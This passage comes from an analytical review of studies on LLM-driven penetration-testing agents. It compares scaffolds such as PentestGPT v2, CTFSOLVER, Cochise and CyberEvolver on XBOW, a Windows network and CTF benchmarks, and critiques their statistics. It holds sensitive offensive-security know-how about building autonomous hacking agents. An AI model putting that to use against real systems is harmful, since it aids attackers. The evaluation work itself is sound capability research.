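Even that drop could be chance. A score near 40% on 104 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/104), or 4.8 points. The 3-point change in the gap depends on four such scores, so its standard error would be about 9 points if they were independent. This overstates the uncertainty, because all the systems faced the same tasks. Counting only the variation between runs gives a smaller estimate. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice on XBOW with GPT-5. It solved 70 tasks both times, but 22 tasks switched between solved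 and unsolved. That implies a standard deviation of √(22/2), or 3.3 tasks, for a single pass, and a standard error of about 6 points for the change in the gap. Taking the best of three passes lowers this a little, but not enough to distinguish a 3-point change from chance.

The differences between the systems are probably real, however. Counting up from last place, the order was AutoPT, PentestGPT, VulnBot and PentestAgent in all six settings of the later experiment. Equally good scaffolds would be very unlikely to produce the same ranking six times.

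One clear strength of the study as a test of shrinkage is that the older systems' XBOW scores lie between 27% and 61%, so saturation cannot have narrowed the gaps between them. A poor fit between scaffold and model is harder to rule out, because engineers had adapted these scaffolds to models like GPT-4o and not to GPT-5. UK AISI offered the same lag in adapting scaffolds as one explanation for the narrowing on a software-engineering test.

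How well a scaffold suits a model can matter more than the model's general strength. Peng and colleagues ran two systems, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, on five models. CTFSOLVER led by 19 points out of 130 with GPT-5.2 and by 7 with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, which is consistent with shrinking gaps, but it trailed by 10 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-strongest. The logs show mundane reasons for these results. XBow-Competition treats any turn without a tool call as the end of the task, and GPT-5.2 sometimes ended a run that way after about 20 of its 100 turns. CTFSOLVER's limit on rounds stopped Gemini when it was close to a solution.

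### Thirteen machines and a Windows network

Deng and colleagues report similar convergence on the 13 machines, with the spread narrowing from two machines with GPT-4o (4 to 6) to one with GPT-5 (7 to 8). But their results table lists Cochise at 4 with GPT-5, so the full GPT-5 range is 4 to 8, and the spread doubled from two machines to four.

Cochise could reasonably be left out because its designers built it for Active Directory, and Deng and colleagues drop it from their later experiment for that reason. The gap between the other four systems narrows from two machines to one. But the XBOW comparison counts five systems, and a difference of one machine is within the variation the paper reports between trials.

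On GOAD, the spread between systems did not shrink. With GPT-4o, Cochise took over one host and the others none. With GPT-5, Cochise took over two and the others one each. With Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the range was 0 to 2. We can learn little about how similar four systems are when they all score zero.

### Two kinds of failure

To find out why the systems failed, Deng and colleagues read 200 records of unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each system. Two researchers labelled the failures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Deng and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed before discussing.

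They sorted the failures into two types. In a "capability gap", the agent describes a correct approach but cannot carry it out because a program is missing or the command is malformed. In a "complexity barrier", the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same session but goes about the task badly.

| Failure | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
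| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Complexity barriers** | **58%** |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one path | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to link completed steps | 12% |

The mix of failures changed with task length. Capability gaps made up 68% of failures on XBOW, while complexity barriers made up 79% on GOAD, so the overall 58% depends on how many records came from each test. XBOW supplies most of the tasks, and if records had been sampled in proportion to tasks, capability gaps would have made up more than half of all failures.

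As a check, the researchers gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. Adding these instructions gained 11 points, nearly as much as the 12-point gap between the five systems on GPT-4o. But PentestGPT had been failing 73% of the tasks, so the documentation fixed only about 15% of its failures, far below the 68% that better tooling supposedly fixes. Fixing some of the remaining failures may have required adding programs as well as instructions.

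The claim that complexity barriers persist as models improve is less well supported. The paper does not break the 200 failures down by model, so it cannot show that the proportion due to complexity barriers stayed the same from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to its introduction, adding difficulty assessment cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27%, but the results sections contain no experiment with those figures.

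*MazeRunner* (2026) divides failures differently, into five classes. One is "premature abandonment", in which an agent finds a workable path and then gives it up. A scaffold that discourages early commitment could make that failure more common.

### How PentestGPT v2 works

Deng and colleagues designed PentestGPT v2 to deal with both types. It is a single agent with three main parts:

- **Tools.** The scaffold gives the model a documented interface to each of 38 security programs. It checks the model's inputs before running a program and converts the output into structured data. It also retrieves documentation when the agent meets something unfamiliar.
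- **Search.** The scaffold stores possible lines of attack as a tree outside the model's context, and gives each branch a difficulty score.
- **Memory.** A database records what the agent has discovered. The model receives the facts that matter for its current branch and short summaries of the others.

The difficulty score is

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

Every term runs from 0 to 1. H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled against the other branches. E is the strength of the evidence so far, C is the share of the context window already used, and S is the success rate of earlier actions on the branch. For a branch with H = 0.8, E = 0.3, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2, the score is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.71.

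When a branch scores above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. When it scores below 0.3, the agent attempts an attack, and for scores in between, the model decides. If a branch still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops it, but can return to it if it gets new credentials. In a pilot study, the estimates of remaining steps were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well, so the formula uses scaled values.

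The agent's behaviour changed as intended. On the 13 machines, it explored 7.8 branches on average, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and changed direction after about 5 steps instead of 12. But on the only machine v2 failed to take over, which used an undocumented protocol, the rule for dropping branches led the agent to abandon the necessary path after three failed attempts.

### Ninety-one per cent against sixty

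With Claude Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning, v2 solved 91% of the XBOW tasks, compared with 60% for the best older system using Opus 4.5. Deng and colleagues give 61% for the older system, but their results table lists that figure under GPT-5.2. These are best-of-three scores. The means they report are 89% for v2 and 59% for the best older system. Version 2 also took over 12 of the 13 machines, compared with 9, and four of the five GOAD hosts, compared with two. In a live competition in 2025, with no published solutions available, it completed 10 of 13 new machines using Claude Opus 4.1.

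This is strong evidence against the view that the older systems were already near the model's limit. The four older systems scored within 9 points of one another on Opus 4.5, and adding one new scaffold widened the range to 40 points. A tester who took the older systems' scores, all below 60%, as the model's approximate limit would have underestimated it by at least 31 points.

The researchers then built v2 up from a plain agent, one part at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

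| Configuration | XBOW | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added (full v2) | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The GOAD column fits the theory, since tools alone did nothing there and search and memory each added a host, though one host is weak evidence. XBOW fits less well, because search and memory contributed 17 points and tools 14, even though most failures on that test were supposedly capability gaps. The order of the steps may have affected these shares. The workaround argument also fits poorly with v2's design, because its tools include retrieval and its memory includes summaries, two of the techniques that newer models were supposed to have made unnecessary.

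The comparison with the older systems held little constant besides the model and the number of trials. Deng and colleagues ran the older systems from published code with default settings and their original tools, but had tuned v2's settings on 30 recorded attempts at other machines. They acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from the older systems, and that v2's lead reflects its tools as well as its architecture.

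The paper describes no common limit on tokens or time. Version 2 made fewer model calls than the older systems on XBOW (a median of 12, compared with 15.6) and 18% more on GOAD, so it did not win just by making many more calls. At the listed prices for GPT-5.2, one pass through all three tests with version 2 costs about $102. At that rate, eighteen passes would use roughly $1,800 of the $2,760 reported for all five systems, leaving about $13 for each pass by an older system. The other model settings may have been much cheaper, but the published figures do not show that spending was equal.

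### The missing comparison with a coding agent

The older systems were all weak for their time. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex on the same 104 tasks with no security-specific additions, and it averaged 67.3% with GPT-5. The five older systems scored between 40% and 49% with that model, even with best-of-three reporting.

*AWE* (2026) reports that MAPTA, a system with separate coordinating, executing and checking roles, solved 76.9% with GPT-5. MAPTA was one of the ten systems that met Deng and colleagues' criteria, but they did not run it. Including its published score would have widened the GPT-5 gap from 9 points to 37. *AWE*'s own agent solved 51.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, also above the range of the five systems that Deng and colleagues ran.

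| Agent on XBOW | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems run by Deng and colleagues | 40–49% | 50–61% |
| Plain Codex, mean of two passes | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| MAPTA | 76.9% | – |
| PentestGPT v2, best of three | – | 85% |

These scores come from different laboratories. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the tasks to make them run, and set their own spending caps. But broken tasks cannot explain the older systems' low scores, because v2 solved up to 91% in Deng and colleagues' own set-up.

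Peng and colleagues found the same weakness under uniform conditions, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model for every system. VulnBot scored 27 out of 130, and a version of PentestGPT modified to run without a human scored 18. Two general coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, scored 69 and 72 with only a short prompt and a standard set of tools.

The scaffold gap between the five systems on GPT-5 was 9 points, but all five scored far below what the model could do. PentestAgent, the best of them, scored 49%, while MAPTA scored 76.9%, so PentestAgent's elicitation gap was at least about 28 points. The invented Model B also had a small scaffold gap and a large elicitation gap.

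v2's lead also looks much smaller next to Codex. With GPT-5.2, the plain agent in the build-up experiment scored 54% and Codex scored 79.8%. A better general-purpose agent could apparently have gained most of the 31 points that v2's three parts added. Dhakal and colleagues put v2's remaining advantage at 5.2 points, but they compare v2's best pass with Codex's average. With v2's mean of 83%, the advantage is about 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

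### Will newer models absorb v2 as well?

Deng and colleagues argue that v2 will stay useful because the need to judge difficulty will remain as models improve. They did not run it on GPT-4o or GPT-5, so we can't check for a trend across model generations. The closest available comparison is between the same models with and without extended reasoning, which raised every system's score. When it was turned on, v2's lead over the best older system stayed at 24 points with GPT-5.2, grew from 27 to 31 with Opus 4.5, and fell from 30 to 25 with Gemini 3 Pro.

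Results on XBOW suggest that newer models can match older ones with less scaffolding. When Dhakal and colleagues moved plain Codex, which lacks v2's tree search and difficulty scores, to GPT-5.5, it averaged 92.3%, slightly more than v2 had with Opus 4.5. Version 2 might do better still on GPT-5.5, but so few tasks remain unsolved that the gain on XBOW could be at most 8 points.

The PentestGPT project has moved towards general agents. Its current version runs on Claude Code or Codex, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). The maintainers compared their three-stage pipeline with a single call to a coding agent, using ten XBOW tasks and four models. The pipeline solved 21 of 40 and the single call solved 22, according to the notes in PentestGPT's *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*. The single call also used about 40% fewer tokens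 on the Codex models. The pipeline did not include v2's tree search, so the comparison does not test that design. The name "PentestGPT" also refers to very different software. The project's repository, PentestGPT, lists 90 of 104 XBOW tasks solved in December 2025, while the "PentestGPT v1.0" in Deng and colleagues' later experiment never solved more than 54%.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, which Deng co-wrote, describes four phases of agent design and links each new phase to a specific weakness in what came before. If that pattern continues, v2's search will help until models become good at judging difficulty themselves.

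Scaffolding gains had not obviously shrunk by September 2026, when Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) reported tests of two other versions of PentestGPT in *Big Enough to Break Out*. They gave both versions a record of earlier findings to see whether forgetting was holding the agents back. Results did not improve, but the targets were so short that the newer agent never lost track of anything. On a longer target, with Claude Opus 5 and no added record, three exploratory runs used up their 60 decisions without breaking in. The agent never repeated an identical task, but it kept dividing its investigation into smaller pieces, and in two runs it never attempted an attack.

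There were only three runs, and the scaffold may have encouraged this behaviour by allowing only one new task per decision. Still, Lovelace and colleagues observed poor planning in a model released well after those in Deng and colleagues' study, which supports the view that planning failures last longer than gaps in tool knowledge. A scaffold like v2 also has the most room to help on long tasks. Most of v2's advantage on XBOW disappeared when it was compared with Codex, but Dhakal and colleagues did not run Codex on GOAD, where v2 led by two hosts.

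## Different scaffolds around one model

Deng and colleagues changed both the model and the scaffold. Several other groups in 2026 varied the scaffold s in S(m, s, b, T) while holding the model m and the tasks T fixed, and ideally the budget b as well. If the scores then differ by more than chance allows, the scaffold must be the cause.

This design measures the scaffold gap for only one model, so it can't show a trend. Comparing gaps from separate studies doesn't solve this, because each team picks its own tasks and scaffolds, and one badly built scaffold can make a gap much wider.

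### Reach and reliability

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three agents of increasing complexity and ran them on 30 web tasks from the XBOW benchmark. All three shared a basic prompt, a method for summarising long histories and two tools, one for terminal commands and one for Python scripts. The simplest was a single agent in a ReAct loop. The second added an evaluator, a second role for the model, which scored each proposed action and could send it back up to three times. The most complex also had a planner, which explored the application first, named the likely weakness and wrote a plan for the other two roles.

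Each agent attempted every task in three independent runs of at most 50 steps each. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5, but only once per task because they kept reaching its usage limit.

| Agent | Model | Runs per task | Tasks solved at least once, of 30 | Successful runs | Mean cost | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 9 | – | $1.43 | 162 s |
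| Single agent | GPT-5 | 3 | 19 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| With evaluator | GPT-5 | 3 | 19 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| With planner and evaluator | GPT-5 | 3 | 19 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 1 | 19 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 | 285 s |

With GPT-5, all three agents solved 19 of the 30 tasks at least once, but the more structured agents succeeded more often. An agent's reach, or pass@k, is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. Its reliability is its success rate across all attempts at those solved tasks. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate per run, or pass@1. For the single agent, this is 19/30 × 45/57, or 50%. The agent with a planner and evaluator had the same reach but a reliability of 93% rather than 79%, so its pass@1 was 19/30 × 53/57, or 59%.

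The scaffold gap in the same runs is therefore 9 points on pass@1 and zero on pass@3. Pass@3 matters more if an attacker can try again, and pass@1 if a failed attempt would alert the defender.

The gain in reliability is probably real. The most structured agent succeeded in eight more runs than the single agent, which is 2.5 times the standard error of that difference. When an agent succeeds in one or two of its three runs on a task, that task adds about 1 to the estimated variance of the agent's total successes. A task with the same result every time adds nothing. The single agent had seven tasks with mixed results and the most structured agent had three, so the standard error is √(7 + 3), or 3.2 runs. The separate contributions of the evaluator (five runs) and the planner (three runs) are too small to distinguish from chance.

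Structure also cut the cost per successful run from about $1.80 to $1.00, although the average run took almost three times as long. Successful runs needed about 11 steps with any of the three agents, so most of the saving came from failed runs. The single agent often used all 50 steps on a task it could not solve, whereas the agent with a planner tended to give up at around 40.

Scaffolds that solve the same number of tasks within three attempts may solve different numbers within thirty. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 14% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. One of the scaffolds might have raised the agent's chance on several tasks from about zero to 5%, and this experiment would probably have missed most of those improvements.

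Changing the model had a much larger effect on reach than changing the scaffold. The single agent went from 9 tasks with GPT-4.1 to 19 with GPT-5. But Bouchari and colleagues did not try the other two scaffolds with GPT-4.1, so their results don't show whether an evaluator or planner would have extended the older model's reach.

Claude Code's result is also better than it looks in the table. It solved 19 tasks with one run per task, while the GPT-5 agents averaged 15, 17 and 18 tasks per run. Some of its lead may come from the model, since it used Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5.

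### Was 19 the limit?

Bouchari and colleagues call 19 of 30 tasks a ceiling. Claude Code and the agent with a planner succeeded and failed on much the same kinds of task, and they took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations in how LLMs reason about security" rather than poor agent design. This is close to a near-ceiling reading, but their analysis of the 11 failures only partly supports it.

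Three of the failures were cross-site scripting tasks, in which the agent must get a web page to run a script that the page's owner did not put there. The planner recognised the weakness every time, but the agents never exploited it. The researchers say this was because neither their system nor Claude Code had a browser. A fourth task required sending requests at almost the same moment, but their scaffold carried out actions one at a time. These are limits of the scaffolds, and shared limits of this kind make different scaffolds stop at the same score.

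The missing browser may not be the whole explanation either. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved a cross-site scripting task from the same benchmark by sending ordinary web requests and reading the replies. In one of the failed runs that Bouchari and colleagues print in full, the single agent had found a way past the application's input filter by step 31 but never used it. It spent much of the rest of the run searching the site's images for the flag.

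Other failures look more like limits of the models. Both systems failed all three tasks that involved flaws in an application's business logic, where the agent has to work out how the application is supposed to behave and then find a way around its rules. The agents kept looking for standard technical weaknesses instead. Neither system identified the weakness on seven tasks in total, so a browser would not have helped with those.

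Opus 4.5 can solve more than 19 of these 30 tasks. In another study, PentestGPT v2 running Opus 4.5 left about nine of the 104 XBOW tasks unsolved in its best pass, so even if all of those were among the 30, it solved about 21 of them.

### Five scaffolds from a company with its own

The three agents in that study were similar, with the same tools and prompt. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work at Alias Robotics, instead compared scaffolds that different organisations had built separately. They ran five of them on 33 Cybench tasks, all with the company's own model, alias2-mini.

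| Set-up | Solved, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four scaffolds run separately, results combined | 17 | $8,841 |
| The same four run in parallel without sharing | 17 | $7,322 |
| The same four sharing notes | 19 | $5,480 |

(The four are all except Mistral Vibe, which the team tested separately. Adding its results brings the combined total to 18.)

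The paper concludes that no single scaffold is best and that combining different ones works better. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it built the system that combines them. But it also built GCAI and CAI, and it published results in which neither did well.

The scaffold gap is eight tasks, or 24 percentage points, far more than Bouchari and colleagues found. Different budgets explain part of it. All five scaffolds had the same time limit on each task, but CAI also stopped after $10 or 100 turns. It issued 386 commands over the whole test, compared with 8,370 for Claude Code. Without CAI, the gap is five tasks. The two best scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code, solved almost the same tasks, with 14 in common, but Codex cost a third as much.

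Each scaffold ran only once on each task, so the results don't show whether a scaffold that failed a task could never solve it or could solve it only some of the time. GCAI might have solved 15 tasks if given three attempts at each.

The same problem affects the combined total, because even four identical scaffolds would have four chances to solve each task. To show that variety helps, the researchers would have needed to run one scaffold four times and compare its combined total with 17. They did not, and they acknowledge that reruns might have recovered some of the tasks that only one scaffold solved.

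The paper contains two partial substitutes for the missing control, and both suggest that using different scaffolds added little. In an earlier test with three attempts per task and a different budget, the same model solved 16 of the 33 tasks, one fewer than the four scaffolds solved together. The parallel runs without sharing, in effect a second attempt by all four scaffolds, also solved 17 tasks, but they gained one that no scaffold had solved before and lost another. Repeating the experiment thus added one new task, as many as adding Mistral Vibe did.

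The rise from 17 to 19 with shared notes is weaker evidence still. The paper lists five tasks that the sharing agents gained, but CAI, which never read or wrote a note, solved three of them, so sharing could account for at most two of the gains. Five gains and one loss from 17 would also make 21, not 19. An appendix table gives different results, with 17 to 20 tasks for each of the four scaffolds and 29 for all four together. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the figures may be left over from runs made before the team fixed its protections against cheating, which other tables mention.

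A better control would be to spend the same amount on repeated runs with Codex alone. Running the four scaffolds with shared notes cost $5,480, enough for about three complete passes with Codex. If those passes also solved 19 tasks, the simpler explanation would be that repeated attempts help.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-strength model so that differences between scaffolds would stay visible. They concede that more capable models may reduce these differences, but predict that variety among scaffolds will matter more on harder tests. Their experiment can't test either prediction because it used only one model. Their choice of model also makes a large gap between scaffolds more likely than it would be in a typical assessment of a leading model.

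### Single agents and teams of agents

Peng and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, with 13 open-source hacking systems and two general coding agents. The main experiment used the same set-up as their knowledge-base tests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model and two attempts at each of 22 XBOW tasks, for a maximum of 130 points. More than 15 people spent over four months reading the logs.

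| System | Design | Score, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Several agents | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Several agents | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Several agents | 77 |
| Kimi CLI with a short prompt | Single agent | 72 |
| Claude Code with a short prompt | Single agent | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 55 |
| Seven other systems | Several agents | 18–54 |

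The three single-agent hacking systems averaged 67 points, and the ten with several agents averaged 51. The best and the worst systems both used several agents, so the number of agents is a poor predictor of the score. Most of the 70-point scaffold gap comes from systems that did worse than a coding agent with a short prompt.

The logs show why many of the elaborate systems did badly. H-Pentest had three planners whose advice sometimes conflicted, and it lost important details because it summarised its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens. In CHYing, the planner offered two options with confidence ratings, but the main agent usually took the first. In a system called sub-agent, the planner received so little information after a failure that it often assigned nearly the same job again. Better engineering could fix all of these faults, so the low scores are weak evidence against dividing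 work among agents in general.

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems with models of the GPT-4 generation. Agents made of several modules repeated commands they had already completed when one module had no record of what another had done. Adding shared memory, messages between modules and better planning helped these agents considerably. Some of those gains probably came from fixing problems that the division into modules had caused and that a single agent with a full history would not have had.

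CTFSOLVER, the winner, uses one agent to explore the application and suggest lines of attack. Separate agents then pursue these suggestions at the same time, for up to 30 rounds each, and all stop when one finds the flag. These agents barely communicate, and Peng and colleagues consider this stage closer to several independent single agents than to a team. CTFSOLVER's 88 points therefore include the benefit of several attempts within each run. Kimi CLI scored 72 without that benefit, and nobody tested it with the same number of attempts.

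A few comparisons within the study involve much smaller changes to the scaffold. XBow-Competition, which is built on Kimi CLI with an added library of security skills and a different prompt, scored 5 points more than Kimi CLI. Tinyctfer is built on Claude Code and scored 1 point less than Claude Code with a short prompt. Tinyctfer makes the model write a Python script for tests that plain Claude Code could do with a single command, which slowed it down and introduced new errors. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115. On one task, it never called the tool designed for the weakness being tested, although that tool was among the 115. One extra flag on a hard task adds 5 points, so all three differences could be due to chance.

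Whether a scaffold runs as one agent or several also depends on the model. Both XBow-Competition and CyberStrikeAI include extra agents, but Peng and colleagues classed them as single-agent systems because, according to the logs, the extra agents never ran. When the researchers switched XBow-Competition to Opus 4.6 without changing the scaffold's code, its main agent started handing parts of a few difficult tasks to a sub-agent, and it solved a hard cross-site scripting task this way.

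One task, which required the agent to find and combine two weaknesses, provides a small test of whether a stronger model can do without part of a scaffold. With DeepSeek-V3.2, only 5 of 30 attempts succeeded. Peng and colleagues credit two of the successes to scaffolds that kept a written record of discoveries and fed it back to the model. XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI, which had no effective record, failed with DeepSeek-V3.2 but solved the task with Opus 4.6. However, Claude Code and Kimi CLI had each solved it once with DeepSeek-V3.2 and a short prompt, so the record was not strictly necessary even for the weaker model, though it seems to have made that model more reliable on this task.

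*When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reports that CAESAR, a team of agents, clearly outperformed a single agent using the same model on 25 competition tasks. But the two worked under very different conditions. A person typed in each of the single agent's commands and passed back the output, because the researchers believed that most current models could not run commands on their own. The team also kept a memory of what it had learned, and its success rate on reverse-engineering tasks rose from almost zero in the first run to about 80% in the fifth. Because later runs could build on earlier ones, the average over five runs is not a single-attempt score. A fair baseline would have been a ReAct agent that ran its own commands and kept notes between attempts.

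### A small scaffold on a Windows network

All of these studies used short, self-contained puzzles. GOAD, the simulated Windows network, takes much longer, so a simple scaffold has more opportunity to lose track of its progress. In *Cochise*, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito tested a 630-line scaffold on it, about a third the size of PentestGPT's core and a fourteenth the size of CAI's. They wanted a simple reference point for other researchers, not the highest possible score.

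The agent has two parts. A planner keeps a tree of tasks and a record of discoveries, and chooses the next task. A new ReAct agent then carries out that task, returns a summary and stops. Only the planner keeps a record of the whole attack. Each ReAct agent starts with an empty context, so the text that the model must process doesn't keep growing over hours of work.

Happe and Cito ran the agent five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent started each run from a computer already inside the network, and it always took over at least one of the network's three domains (groups of accounts and computers administered together). With each model, it took over all three domains in three of the five runs. Deng and colleagues had tested an earlier version of Cochise with GPT-5, and it took over two of the five computers. The newer models probably explain much of the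 improvement, although the agent had also changed and the two teams measured success differently.

The two models reached the same result at different speeds. Opus 4.7 took over about 38 accounts an hour at a cost of $21, and Gemini 3 Flash took over about 16 an hour for less than $2. Happe and Cito think that networks of this difficulty now leave little room to measure further progress. That is true of how far the models can get, since both can take over the whole network, but their reliability can still improve. A 60% success rate over only five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

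Mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler scaffold written for software engineering, did worse when Happe and Cito tried it on the same network in pilot runs. It carried out the first break-in but did not go on to a multi-stage attack, and they point out that it has no means of managing a long task. This suggests that some scaffolding still matters on long attacks, and that a few hundred lines of code may be enough. Happe and Cito describe the result as an observation about one scaffold and one model at one time. They do not report the number of runs, and they did not test Cochise without its planner.

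Happe and Cito expect any given task to need less scaffolding as models improve. They have seen simple scaffolds with stronger models gradually replace the complicated early ones in their field. This is an informed account, but their experiment doesn't test it because they never ran a larger scaffold alongside Cochise.

They also argue that scaffolds will remain useful for smaller models. Organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company often want a model they can run themselves, and earlier work found that scaffolds that simplify the available actions help such models attack networks of several machines. If they are right, a small scaffold gap on a leading model is weak evidence of the gap on a small open one. Models may need some minimum ability to benefit, however, since Project Naptime's tools barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo.

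## Deliberate attempts to build a better scaffold

The comparisons so far mostly used existing scaffolds, so several may have stopped at the same score because they shared a weakness. Engineers can test this by trying to build a scaffold that scores higher. If a few weeks of targeted work raise the score, the plateau was not the model's limit. Failure to raise it is weaker evidence that the model has reached its limit, because the engineers may have worked on the wrong part of the scaffold.

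### Two weeks at the UK AI Security Institute

In December 2025, UK AISI reported that its staff had spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model. They updated the tool the agent uses to run commands, changed the system prompts (partly to cover known attack patterns) and restructured the agent to handle long tasks better. The model's single-attempt score on the institute's hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

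The new scaffold improved on the best one the institute had at the time, whereas much of the early gain on InterCode-CTF came from fixing a neglected baseline. Both agents could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so a larger budget does not explain the gain. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed.

UK AISI has not disclosed the model, the tasks or how much each change contributed. Part of the gain may also come from overfitting, because the main text gives the gain on a "development set", which usually means the tasks that engineers consult while tuning. A scaffold tuned and tested on the same tasks may fit their quirks and gain less on new ones. But according to the chart's caption, the tuning used a separate set of development tasks. If that is right, overfitting matters less, though tasks from one institute probably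 resemble one another.

The result is good evidence that the old score could be beaten, but it doesn't show by how much. A third week, or a second team, might have added another 10 points or nothing. UK AISI admits it does not always run such experiments on the models it tests.

### Letting software search for the scaffold

AgentFlow, which Liu and colleagues introduced in April 2026, automates this kind of work. According to Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a summary of their paper, each candidate scaffold is a short program that describes a graph. The nodes are agents, each with a role, a prompt, a model and some tools. The links determine which agent receives another's output and when an agent tries again.

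In each round, AgentFlow proposes a new graph, using an archive of earlier candidates and a diagnosis of what went wrong. It checks that the program parses, that the agents connect properly and that the scaffold runs on one trial task. About a fifth of the candidates fail these checks. AgentFlow scores the rest on the full set of tasks. It bases the next diagnosis on the passes and failures, the error messages and a record of which lines of the target program ran.

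With Claude Opus 4.6, the search raised the score on TerminalBench-2 from 35.2% to 84.3%. The first five steps, which fixed tools and coordination, added 28.8 of the 49.1 points gained. Specialist agents and retry rules added another 15.8, and running several agents in parallel and merging their results added 4.5. The score does not measure hacking specifically, because security is only one of several subjects covered by the test's 89 tasks (Vaughan, 2026, *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*).

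The 49-point gain also depends heavily on how weak the starting scaffold was. *Automated Harness Synthesis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that AgentFlow finished only 2.9 points above ForgeCode, a rival scaffold, on the same test. That gap is two or three tasks out of 89, and a single score at this level has a standard error of about 4 points. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six benchmarks, with its automated search gaining 10.89 points over a plain scaffold but only 3.95 over an earlier search system. The small gaps between good scaffolds give the near-ceiling reading some support. AgentFlow's search also appears to have scored its candidates on the same benchmark that supplied the final result, which would inflate its score.

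Liu and colleagues also ran the same loop on the code of Google Chrome, using the open model Kimi K2.5. The loop found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which Google confirmed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that this took seven days on a cluster of 192 GPUs. Without a count for a plain scaffold on the same hardware, the result doesn't show how much the search added.

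### A search on hacking tasks

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline. The system starts from a minimal agent, adapted from mini-SWE-agent, and rewrites its scaffold separately for each target. When an attempt fails, a language model summarises the log, suggests causes and rates the agent's progress from 0 to 100. The system keeps the highest-rated agents and produces several variants of each by editing the general strategy, the rules for issuing commands, the handling of output and a library of skills. It undoes any edit that stops the agent from running. The process ends when a variant solves the task or after 16 attempts.

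They tested it with four models on three sets of tasks: the university-level NYU CTF Bench, AutoPenBench, which has 33 penetration-testing exercises, and CVE-Bench, which has 40 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. They ran CVE-Bench with and without a description of the vulnerability. The table shows averages across the four models. For the specialist agents, which human experts designed, it uses the better of two agents for each model.

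| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal agent, 4 attempts | Better specialist agent, 4 attempts | Minimal agent, 16 attempts | Evolving agent, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 24.9 | 29.3 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| AutoPenBench | 43.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 65.9 |
| CVE-Bench, no description | 16.6 | 23.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| CVE-Bench, with description | 27.0 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 37.5 |
| Average | 28.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 43.0 |

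On average, the minimal agent and the better specialist scored within a percentage point of each other, although the specialists did better on some tests and worse on others. Giving the minimal agent 16 attempts instead of four barely helped. The evolving agent solved 43% with the same models and no more attempts, whereas the other three results would have suggested a limit of about 30%. It also used 17.5% fewer tokens than the 16 independent attempts.

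This is the closest thing in the security literature to the invented Model B, but the gain does not come purely from better scaffolds. The evolving agent learns from its failures on the task it is trying to solve, so part of its advantage could come from remembering what it had already tried. As a control, Fan and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 with an existing method called ACE, which kept written notes on each target across 16 attempts. On the three test sets where they report this comparison, the minimal agent averaged 40.1%, ACE 41.7% and the evolving agent 55.0%. Notes alone, at least as ACE keeps them, apparently account for little of the gain.

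The paper did not test whether a scaffold evolved on one target helps on another. This limits what the result implies for attackers, who can retry freely against a copy of some software but not against a live system that locks them out.

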